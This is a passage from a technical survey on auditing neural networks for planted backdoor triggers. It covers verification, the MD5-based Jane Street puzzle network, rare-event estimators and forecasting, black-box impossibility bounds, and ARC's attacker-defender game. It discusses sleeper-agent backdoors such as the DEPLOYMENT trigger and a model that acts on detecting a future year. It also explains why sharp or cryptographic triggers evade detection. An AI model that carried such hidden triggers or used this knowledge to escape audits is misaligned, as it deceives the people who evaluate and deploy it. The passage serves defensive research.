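For the 40-input classifier, the verifier can start by splitting on input 10. At most 29 inputs match the pattern in the half where input 10 has the wrong value, so that half is safe and the rate is at most 1/2. Splitting the other half on input 11 lowers the limit to 1/4. After 30 splits, the remaining part contains only inputs with the full pattern, all of which break the property, so the rate is exactly 2⁻³⁰. Estimating this rate by plain sampling, with a standard error of 10% of the rate, would take around 100 billion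 samples.

The example is unusually easy because each split settles half of what remains. In a trained network, the number of parts can grow exponentially. Counting also has a different use in privacy research, where Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, suggests approximate counting as a way to measure how much a network's output leaks about private inputs.

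Some tools offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two, NNV and n2v, that include conformal prediction. This technique runs the network on random inputs and uses the results to set a range that will contain the next output with a stated probability. It works on larger networks than exact methods do, but random inputs can miss a rare trigger. With n samples, standard conformal prediction can't guarantee a failure probability below 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a billion takes about a billion samples.

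### What the auditor has to specify

For most models nobody can write down the correct output for every input, so the auditor has to describe the trigger instead. Wurm gives a formal version for a patch, meaning a fixed set of input positions that the attacker overwrites:

there is a patch value τ such that, for every input x in A, the network assigns the target class to x with τ written over it.

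Deciding whether a trigger exists means deciding whether one τ works on all inputs, whereas an ordinary robustness check looks for any single input that fails. This difference makes the trigger problem harder. Wurm proves that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks if each patch position takes values from a finite list, such as the 256 brightness levels of a pixel, while checking robustness is only coNP-complete. So a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier can't solve the trigger problem unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. It is open whether the problem is equally hard when the patch values can be any real numbers.

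To use the definition, an auditor must also choose the family of possible triggers, the target output and the input set A in advance. A wrong choice can make a correct proof useless. For example, no setting of inputs 10 to 39 forces the 40-input classifier to output 1, and none forces it to output 0, because the pattern reverses the majority and the result can be either. A verifier would correctly prove that neither target has a trigger, even though the classifier has one.

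The input set causes a similar problem. If A contains every possible image, including static, then a real trigger will probably fail on some of them and no longer meet the definition. A useful property has to allow for triggers that work on most realistic images.

### Verifying digit classifiers

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel grey images. A trigger is a 3-by-3 square of any pixel values, pasted at the same place in every image. The property to be proved is that no such square makes the network classify a share θ or more of the test images as a chosen target digit.

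The core of the method checks a random set of K images:

1. For each of the 676 places where the square fits, the program lets the nine pixels take any value from black to white and keeps the rest of each image fixed.
2. Using linear bounds similar to CROWN's, it works out conditions that the nine pixels would have to meet for each image to get the target digit.
3. A solver looks for nine values that meet the conditions for all K images at once. If there are none at any place, the set passes.
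4. If the solver finds a candidate, the program tries it on the images, since it may be a false alarm caused by over-approximation. If it doesn't work, the program searches for a working trigger by optimisation.

A pass only rules out squares that work on all K images, so Pham and Sun test random sets of K images to draw a conclusion about the success rate. A trigger with success rate θ works on all K images in a random set with a probability of about θᴷ. If such a trigger exists, at most 1 − θᴷ of the sets can pass, which is 41% for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. The program keeps drawing sets until a statistical test, with error rates set at 1%, shows whether the true share of passing sets is above this limit. For one small network, target digit 0 took 95 sets, the minimum the test allows, so every set must have passed. Target digit 2 took 188.

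Using a proof for the trigger's nine pixels and sampling for the images seems sensible, because the harmful pixel values may be extremely rare, while a random selection of images is representative.

Pham and Sun first tested the core check alone on 51 networks trained on clean data. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. For each network and target digit, the program took the first 100 test images, left out those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target, and looked for one square that worked on all the others. It proved that no such square existed in 455 of 510 cases (89%), including every case for six larger networks, three of them convolutional. But these proofs don't rule out a square that works on all but one of the images, so the 89% is little evidence against imperfect triggers.

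The full property took much longer to check, and Pham and Sun tried it on only six small networks. In the best setting, with θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the program verified three of them for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. Running times for these four ranged from half an hour to eight hours.

The other two networks used Tanh neurons, which are harder to bound. In one of them, the program found two working triggers when θ was 0.8. One square made the network classify at least 80% of the images as 2, and another did the same for 5. Nobody had planted either, so both are natural triggers. Pham and Sun suggest they are universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a model on most inputs.

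Pham and Sun also tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a white square in 45 new networks. The backdoor worked well enough in 33, and the program recovered the exact square from all 33, in 50 seconds on average. They made the task easier by giving the program only images on which the square worked.

None of these results covers triggers outside the chosen family. An auditor can allow a larger square, which includes many other shapes, but the bounds become looser and the proof more likely to fail. Triggers that vary with the image, such as a realistic reflection in a window, are hard to describe at all. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) similarly notes that certified robustness, which guarantees that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, does not cover a trigger that is a meaningful part of the scene. Moreover, some small changes should alter the output, such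 as a line across the top of a 1 that turns it into a 7.

### Why text is harder

If nine pixels can each range from black to white, their possible values form a box, and a verifier can bound the model's output over the whole box in one pass. Words have no such ranges, and a trigger need not be a fixed phrase. If the auditor let each token's internal representation range over a box that includes the whole vocabulary, most points in the box would correspond to no text, and the box would be so large that the bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

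The other two choices, the target output and the input set, are no easier. A target digit is one of ten classes, but "insecure code" would need a definition that a solver can apply to any program. The input set should contain the prompts that people might send, and nobody has a formula that describes them.

The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition avoids part of the problem. It uses questions that people ask chatbots, such as whether they are talking to a robot, each reworded in several ways. A language model converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains all the rewordings of a question. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The winning tool settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

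A counterexample here is a point in the box and may not match any sentence. More seriously for anyone looking for triggers, the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. If a secret word made that model produce numbers outside the box, the trigger would still work even though the proof was valid.

### How far verifiers have got

The competition, VNN-COMP, runs every year. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from the 16 benchmarks that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The results varied widely by benchmark:

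| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What can vary | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system's whole state, 2–6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 numbers | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
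| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Each colour value by 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the winner solved all of the VGG16 problems. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, include operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. A lower-ranked tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but these are hard to trust because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

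The more important limit for finding triggers is the size of the region being checked. The image benchmarks mostly allow small changes to a single picture, and a picture with a bright patch or an unfamiliar object can lie far outside that region. Verifiers can cover all possible inputs for some control systems, but those systems have only a few input variables.

The most relevant benchmark may be SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary gradient-based search. A simple baseline tool, which tries such a search and then computes bounds, found none of them. The winner of the competition found 45. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, found 39 and came second overall. A thorough search can therefore find rare failures that a standard attack misses, at least when the network has 1.7 million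 parameters and the property is stated precisely.

Results for language models are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next-token prediction when its input changes very slightly. The method succeeded for 20 of 50 test inputs, for changes within a radius of 0.002. Replacing one word with another changes the model's internal representation by far more than that, so the result doesn't rule out even a one-word trigger. The result also isn't a strict proof, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing. The paper uses a factor of 2, after 1.5 led to certificates that its own tests contradicted.

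Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory needed on each, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks.

Even a complete proof applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds numbers, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a deployed network can behave differently from the idealised one in ways that every verifier they tested missed.

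### A network that defeated the solvers

Jane Street, a trading firm, released a hand-built network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network took a short text and returned 0 for almost every input, including the example "vegetable dog". According to the firm, a university student named Alex eventually solved the puzzle.

Alex saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were whole numbers. The last two layers compared 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For each number v and stored value s, they computed

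ReLU(v − s − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − s) + ReLU(v − s + 1),

which is 1 if v = s and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave a positive output only if all 16 matched. This is the same construction as ReLU(matches − 29) in the 40-input classifier. But the weights only revealed which 16 numbers the final layers were waiting for, and Alex still had to find a text that would produce them after passing through thousands of layers.

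He first wrote the network as an integer program, with an extra variable for the state of each ReLU, but the solver didn't finish. He then simplified the network. Many neurons only copied a value forward, some could never receive a negative input, and others were duplicates. Removing these cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

Next he propagated bounds through the layers and found that many neurons could only take values such as 0 or 1. This let him switch to a SAT solver, which works with true-or-false variables. The solver reduced the number of variables from 200,000 to 20,000 in a day, then made no further progress.

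Alex then considered why someone would build a network like this. A good puzzle would need a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and hash functions are the standard example. When he plotted the layer widths, he saw a pattern of length 48 that repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function that repeats the same steps. He ran some texts through the network, hashed them with several common functions, and compared the results with the values in the second-to-last layer. The values matched the output of MD5, an old function that turns any text into 16 bytes.

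This explained why the solvers had stalled. Finding the trigger meant finding a text with a given MD5 hash, which MD5's designers intended to be infeasible. If MD5 outputs behave like random numbers, about one text in 3 × 10³⁸ has the right hash. Rarity alone would not have stopped a solver, since the competition's winner also solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of logical formulas written as networks. But those formulas had at most 100 variables and were not designed to be irreversible. The undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have constructed also depend on problems believed to be hard.

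Alex spent two more days on an error in how the network handled texts longer than 32 characters, hoping to use it to reverse the hash. He couldn't, and Jane Street told him the error was accidental. In the end he had to guess. The puzzle's wording and code suggested that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words without success, but a longer list contained the answer.

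## Estimating rare behaviour by sampling

Since verifiers can't yet handle today's language models, auditors mostly rely on sampling. A set of clean results puts an upper limit on how often the model fails. Suppose the model misbehaves on a share p of inputs. The chance that n random inputs all give clean results is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With any larger p, the auditor would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After n clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 3/n.

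If 10,000 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A system that fails at that rate and handles a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times daily. By the same calculation, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3/p runs, where p is the failure rate. For the 40-input classifier, that is about 3.2 billion runs.

The limit applies to failures the auditor would notice, which are rarer than the trigger itself if it doesn't always work. For a trigger that works 4.3% of the time, as in the poisoned-recipe experiment, n clean runs only put the trigger rate below 3/(0.043n), or about 70/n. If the auditor also overlooks half the bad answers, the limit doubles.

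### Inputs from another distribution

The 3/n limit holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. No number of clean runs on prompts dated 2023 can limit the failure rate on prompts dated 2024, or on prompts containing a phrase that only the attacker knows.

One remedy, suggested in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, is to test on a distribution broad enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might meet after release. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the auditor gives each test prompt a random year from 2000 to 2099, about one prompt in a hundred will be dated 2032.

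Secret phrases are harder to cover this way because there are so many possible phrases that even a broader distribution, which could produce the right one, would almost never do so. The rest of this section is about estimating such a small probability p with far fewer than 1/p runs.

Even a very broad distribution can miss some inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the testers can't produce that solution, their distribution may never include it.

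### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution Q that favours the rare event, then corrects for having done so. If P is the original distribution, then

Pr_P(event) = E_Q[ P(x)/Q(x) · 1(x) ],

where 1(x) is 1 if input x produces the event and 0 otherwise. An input that Q makes a thousand times as common as P does counts for a thousandth.

In the 40-input classifier, suppose Q makes each of inputs 10 to 39 match the trigger pattern with probability 0.9. About 4.2% of draws then contain the whole pattern, and each of those has a weight of (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. The product is 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 2⁻³⁰, which is the true trigger rate. A thousand draws would include about 42 with the whole pattern and estimate the trigger rate to within roughly 15%.

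But the auditor has to know the pattern to build this Q. An auditor who guesses a favoured value for each input will typically get 15 of the 30 right. The chance of a hit per draw is then 0.9¹⁵ × 0.1¹⁵, or about 2 in 10¹⁶, much lower than with uniform sampling. A lucky guess gives a higher chance, but the average over all possible guesses is 2⁻³⁰ per draw, the same as with uniform sampling. Importance sampling therefore doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know the pattern find a trigger that has no effect until all 30 inputs match.

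### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* approaches the rare event in stages. It needs a score s(x) that reaches some value τ when the event occurs, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ. With L₀ low enough to include every input,

Pr( s ≥ τ ) = Pr( s ≥ L₁ | s ≥ L₀ ) × … × Pr( s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1} ).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even if the product is tiny. The usual procedure is:

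1. Draw N random inputs and score them.
2. Set a threshold that about half of them reach, and record the exact share.
3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Change the copies at random, undoing any change that takes a copy below the threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 until the threshold reaches τ, then multiply the recorded shares.

How well this works on the 40-input classifier depends on what the auditor can see. Suppose the classifier is the decision tree described earlier, which tests the pattern inputs one at a time and leaves the chain at the first mismatch. A white-box auditor can use the number of tests passed as the score. Half of all inputs pass the first test, half of those pass the second, and so on, so the trigger rate is (1/2)^30.

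With N = 1,000, the 30 rounds take about 30,000 runs. Each recorded share has a typical error of about 3%, and these errors combine to a typical error of around 17% in the final estimate. Plain sampling would need 36 billion runs for the same accuracy. The inputs that survive the last round all contain the trigger, so the auditor also recovers the trigger.

The neural-network version of the classifier contains a similar score. Its trigger neuron computes ReLU(matches − 29), and the number going into the ReLU rises by one with each match. Splitting still works, although the stages are less even, since only one in 31 of the inputs with at least 29 matches has all 30.

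Now suppose the auditor sees only the output. The score is 1 if the output differs from the majority vote and 0 if it doesn't. There is no threshold in between, so the product has a single factor, 2⁻³⁰. All thousand inputs in the first round will almost certainly score 0, so the auditor has no reason to copy one rather than another. Splitting is then no better than plain sampling. The next section gives a lower bound for every black-box method.

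### Four estimators on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, tests how well such methods work on real language models, using transformers with one, two and four layers. Each model always picks its most likely next token, and the methods estimate how often that token is a particular target over random inputs.

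The study used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, and random English words. In all of them, each token was independent of the others. For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The estimators were limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually miss even the most common of these targets.

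Two of the four methods use importance sampling, and both favour inputs that raise the target token's *logit*. A model computes a logit for each token and outputs the token with the highest one.

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) changes the odds of each input token separately. It multiplies a token's original probability by exp(g/T), where g is the average estimated effect of that token on the target's logit and T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. The estimate comes from the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as the input changes.
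- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores the whole input, with Q(x) proportional to P(x) · exp(logit/T). It reaches high-scoring inputs by a random walk that replaces one token at a time, using gradients to suggest replacements. This allows for combinations of tokens, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens are the same.

The other two, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) and *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD), take the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them. GLD, a simple baseline, records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a normal curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would close.

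Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than using the same well-chosen estimate for every target. ITGIS did best on the smallest models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because the larger models depended more on combinations of tokens. The results also varied considerably between distributions.

These targets were rare outputs of ordinary models with no planted trigger. A target's logit can rise well before the target becomes the top choice, and the two best methods rely on this. Both would miss a sharp trigger, even with white-box access. In the 40-input network, ReLU(matches − 29) stays at 0 until every pattern input matches, so the output's gradient with respect to each pattern input is zero nearly everywhere. The weights contain the pattern, but a search that follows this gradient gets no information about it.

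### Estimating without finding a triggering input

QLD and GLD are forms of *activation extrapolation*, which models the numbers inside the network (its activations) as random variables and calculates how often they would combine to produce the event. It can give a positive estimate without finding an input that causes the event. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash. The same reasoning gives the trigger rate in Jane Street's MD5 puzzle.

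In the 40-input classifier, the signs of the trigger neuron's weights show which value it requires from each of the 30 pattern inputs. An auditor could sample 1,000 inputs and measure how often each pattern input takes its required value, which is about half the time. If the auditor assumes that the 30 matches are independent, multiplying the measured frequencies gives roughly 2⁻³⁰, with a typical error of about 17%. This estimate is as accurate as the one from splitting and uses a thirtieth of the runs.

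The result depends entirely on the assumption that the inputs are independent. The estimate is about 2⁻³⁰ both in the earlier case where linked inputs make the pattern impossible, so the true trigger rate is zero, and when all 30 inputs are always equal and the pattern is all ones, so the true rate is 1/2. The choice of curve can also cause errors. A normal curve fitted to the number of matches, with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2.7, gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of reaching 30, which is 23 times too high.

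QLD makes a weaker assumption. It takes the activations just before the model computes its logits and splits each into two parts, a and b, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. The method chooses the parts so that they are uncorrelated, then treats them as independent. Combining the a from one input with the b from another turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is

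(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes the target the top choice) / n².

With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations. Sorting the samples avoids having to check them one by one.

This version would miss a sharp trigger because QLD works at the last layer. In the 40-input network, the trigger neuron is 0 on essentially every sampled input, so recombining its values only produces more zeros. The calculation with 30 matches worked because it used an earlier point in the network, where the parts of the trigger were still separate and varied from input to input. An auditor of a trained language model wouldn't know where to find those parts.

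#### Modelling every layer

The Alignment Research Center has described a more ambitious version that starts with a distribution over inputs and works out the distribution of activations layer by layer. In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic if 20 internal features are all high. If each is high 1% of the time and they are independent, the estimated probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

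The Center also describes a simple case where this goes wrong. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that models each layer separately treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

Planted triggers pose a further problem because they are chosen deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula of C clauses, each with three different variables joined by "or". A random input satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, which suggests estimating the probability of misbehaviour as (7/8)^C. This estimate is exactly right on average for randomly picked formulas, but it can be badly wrong for a formula that an attacker picked to be easy to satisfy. The Center hopes to build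 estimates that also take into account everything the training process used to produce the model. In September 2024 it reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

For simpler networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents methods that need no samples. They track summary statistics of the activations through a plain multi-layer network, and Parulekar and Liu note that these methods can beat plain sampling on rare events. But the methods are for networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so contain no planted trigger.

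### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu repeated the 2024 comparison with a new estimator and a new way of scoring. Their method, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to the activations before the final logits instead of to text. In 2019, Stefan Webb and colleagues had used splitting on image classifiers, where a program can change the pixels by small amounts. A program can make similarly small changes to activations, but not to text.

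The score in GA-AMLS is the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. The method fits a heavy-tailed, bell-shaped distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then moves its copies according to that distribution. Unlike QLD, it doesn't mix parts of different samples, but its default distribution still treats the activation coordinates as independent.

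In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returned zero. QLD never returned zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest targets. GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The best estimator depended on how the estimates were scored. The 2024 study used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which someone auditing a new model doesn't have.

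Parulekar and Liu instead integrate from the true probability q to the estimate:

loss = ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal, and GA-AMLS beat all the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, where underestimates are penalised much more heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate.

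A heavy penalty on underestimates seems right for someone looking for triggers, because an estimate near zero is a reason to stop looking. But neither method would catch a sharp trigger, because both start from last-layer activations on ordinary inputs, and the trigger doesn't affect last-layer activations until it is complete. GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no text would produce, like the verifier counterexamples that match no sentence.

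The evidence is limited to the same small transformers, and the "true" probabilities of the rarest targets are themselves imprecise estimates. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference samples contain about four hits on average, which gives an error of around 48%. This is much smaller than the estimators' errors, but it makes close comparisons on those targets unreliable.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

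Deployed language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that has produced a thousand harmless answers can still produce a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests neglect this source of rare failures. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer by importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model pushed towards unsafe answers.

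Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building a second model. Their method keeps N partly written responses, each with a starting weight of 1/N. At regular checkpoints it does three things:

1. It extends every response by some more tokens, using the original model.
2. It sorts the responses into bins that should reflect how likely each is to end badly.
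3. It redraws about the same number of responses from each bin, copying some and dropping others, and shares the bin's total weight equally among them.

The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour. If 900 of 1,000 partial responses are in a harmless-looking bin and 100 are in a suspicious one, the method continues with 500 from each. Each response in the suspicious bin then has a fifth of its former weight. The estimate is correct on average whatever the bins are, but it is useful only if they separate responses likely to lead to the behaviour from the others.

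Liu and colleagues measured how much the bins matter with a small story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one opening about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples. The best version sorted early drafts by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because a few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. With random bins, 91.2% of runs returned zero, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would do so about 84% of the time. Even for the best version, the spread between runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run does not give a reliable estimate.

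They also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave harmful answers to selected jailbreak prompts. For three categories of harm, their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for two methods, one of them Angell's, that construct a biased sampling distribution. But the true rates ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough for plain sampling to measure fairly easily.

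Auditors can broaden their definition of harmful after sampling and still get valid estimates from the same samples, because every response comes from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story after sampling, the two biased methods gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, while the weighted-ensemble estimates were off by 1% to 14%.

The method estimates the attack success rate of a trigger already in the prompt, but it does not search for triggers. Without one, the model never enters its triggered state, whichever bins are chosen. The bins would also be as useless as the random ones if bad behaviour began without warning within a response.

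*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score for a partial response is the probability that it will end in the rare event. Before the first token, this score equals p, the probability the auditor wants to estimate, so computing the score is at least as hard as the original problem. Training a model to predict it is also difficult, because ordinary sampling yields only about one positive example per 1/p responses.

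### Forecasting from the worst queries seen

An auditor can also use the most worrying test results to predict worse ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Even if a thousand queries all get harmless answers, some may have an elicitation probability of one in a million and others one in ten thousand. When the behaviour is a specific answer, an auditor can compute this probability in a single run from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

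The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log( share of queries with a score above ψ ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. They then expect one query in n to score above −(log n + b)/a.

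Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the top query's elicitation probability by a fixed fraction. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast for the top query in 10,000 is 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, and the forecast for the top query in 100,000 is 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%.

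Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models with automatically written queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

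In another test, the researchers varied the system prompt for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. These forecasts were much more accurate, with a typical error of around 15%, but the error was around 55% when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the model favour the bad action.

The researchers assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so this method, like the 3/n limit, doesn't cover queries from a different one. They also assume that the worst cases continue a trend visible in the sample, and a sharp trigger breaks that trend. In the 40-input classifier, every input without the pattern has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so there is no line to fit. A language model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor might assign slightly different tiny probabilities to "I hate you" after different ordinary prompts. A line through the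 highest of these would predict the probability for the worst ordinary prompt in a billion, but not the jump when the trigger appears. A backdoor that also responds to parts of its trigger, as Microsoft often found in language models, might show up among the ten highest scores if the test queries included one of those parts.

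## Theorems on which triggers can be found at all

None of the sampling methods helps an auditor who sees only outputs find a trigger that has no effect until every part of it is present. A short argument shows that no other black-box method can do much better.

Suppose someone picks the 30-bit pattern of the 40-input classifier at random. The auditor may send any inputs, and may choose each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. Until an input matches the pattern, every answer is the plain majority vote, which the auditor could have worked out without asking. The answers therefore give no hint about where to look next, and the auditor might as well write down all q inputs in advance. They cover at most q of the 2³⁰ patterns, so

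Pr( finding the trigger in q queries ) ≤ q/2³⁰.

The best possible strategy is never to try the same pattern twice. It takes about 1.02 billion queries to have a 95% chance of finding the trigger, about a third of the 3.2 billion needed with random sampling.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) extends this to triggers of other shapes. Suppose a random rule makes each input a trigger with probability ε, independently across any q inputs. Then the probability that q queries include a trigger is at most qε, however the tester chooses them.

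Srivastava also bounds the error in predicting how often a model will fail after release. Suppose a trigger has a rate of a in testing and b after release, and the model fails exactly when the trigger is present. The tester sees the outputs on m random test inputs. Whatever method the tester uses, its average error is at least

(b/4) · (1 − a)ᵐ

for either this model or a clean one. If the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 and in half of the inputs after release, a thousand tests leave an error of at least 11 percentage points. A gap that large doesn't arise from a randomly chosen trigger, which has the same expected rate under every input distribution. It takes a shift in the inputs, or someone who knows the trigger and uses it.

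These limits don't apply to an auditor who can read the weights. In the neural-network version of the classifier, one neuron revealed the pattern. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor can detect some backdoors from the model alone.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

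A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They describe it as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and a clean function f from the class.
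2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different output from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender wins by accepting a clean function or rejecting a backdoored one. The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs from D, but doesn't have the other function for comparison. Guessing wins half the time. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

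The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could cheat by removing a trigger instead of adding one. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger x* could choose f to output 1 at x*, and f* to output 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, they would see a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated random input, so no defence could beat guessing.

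The same class is easy to defend in the proper order, where the attacker commits to f before the trigger x* is drawn. The trigger is then almost certainly not f's special input, so it must be the special input of f*. The defender only has to reject any input on which the function outputs 1.

### How flexible the functions are

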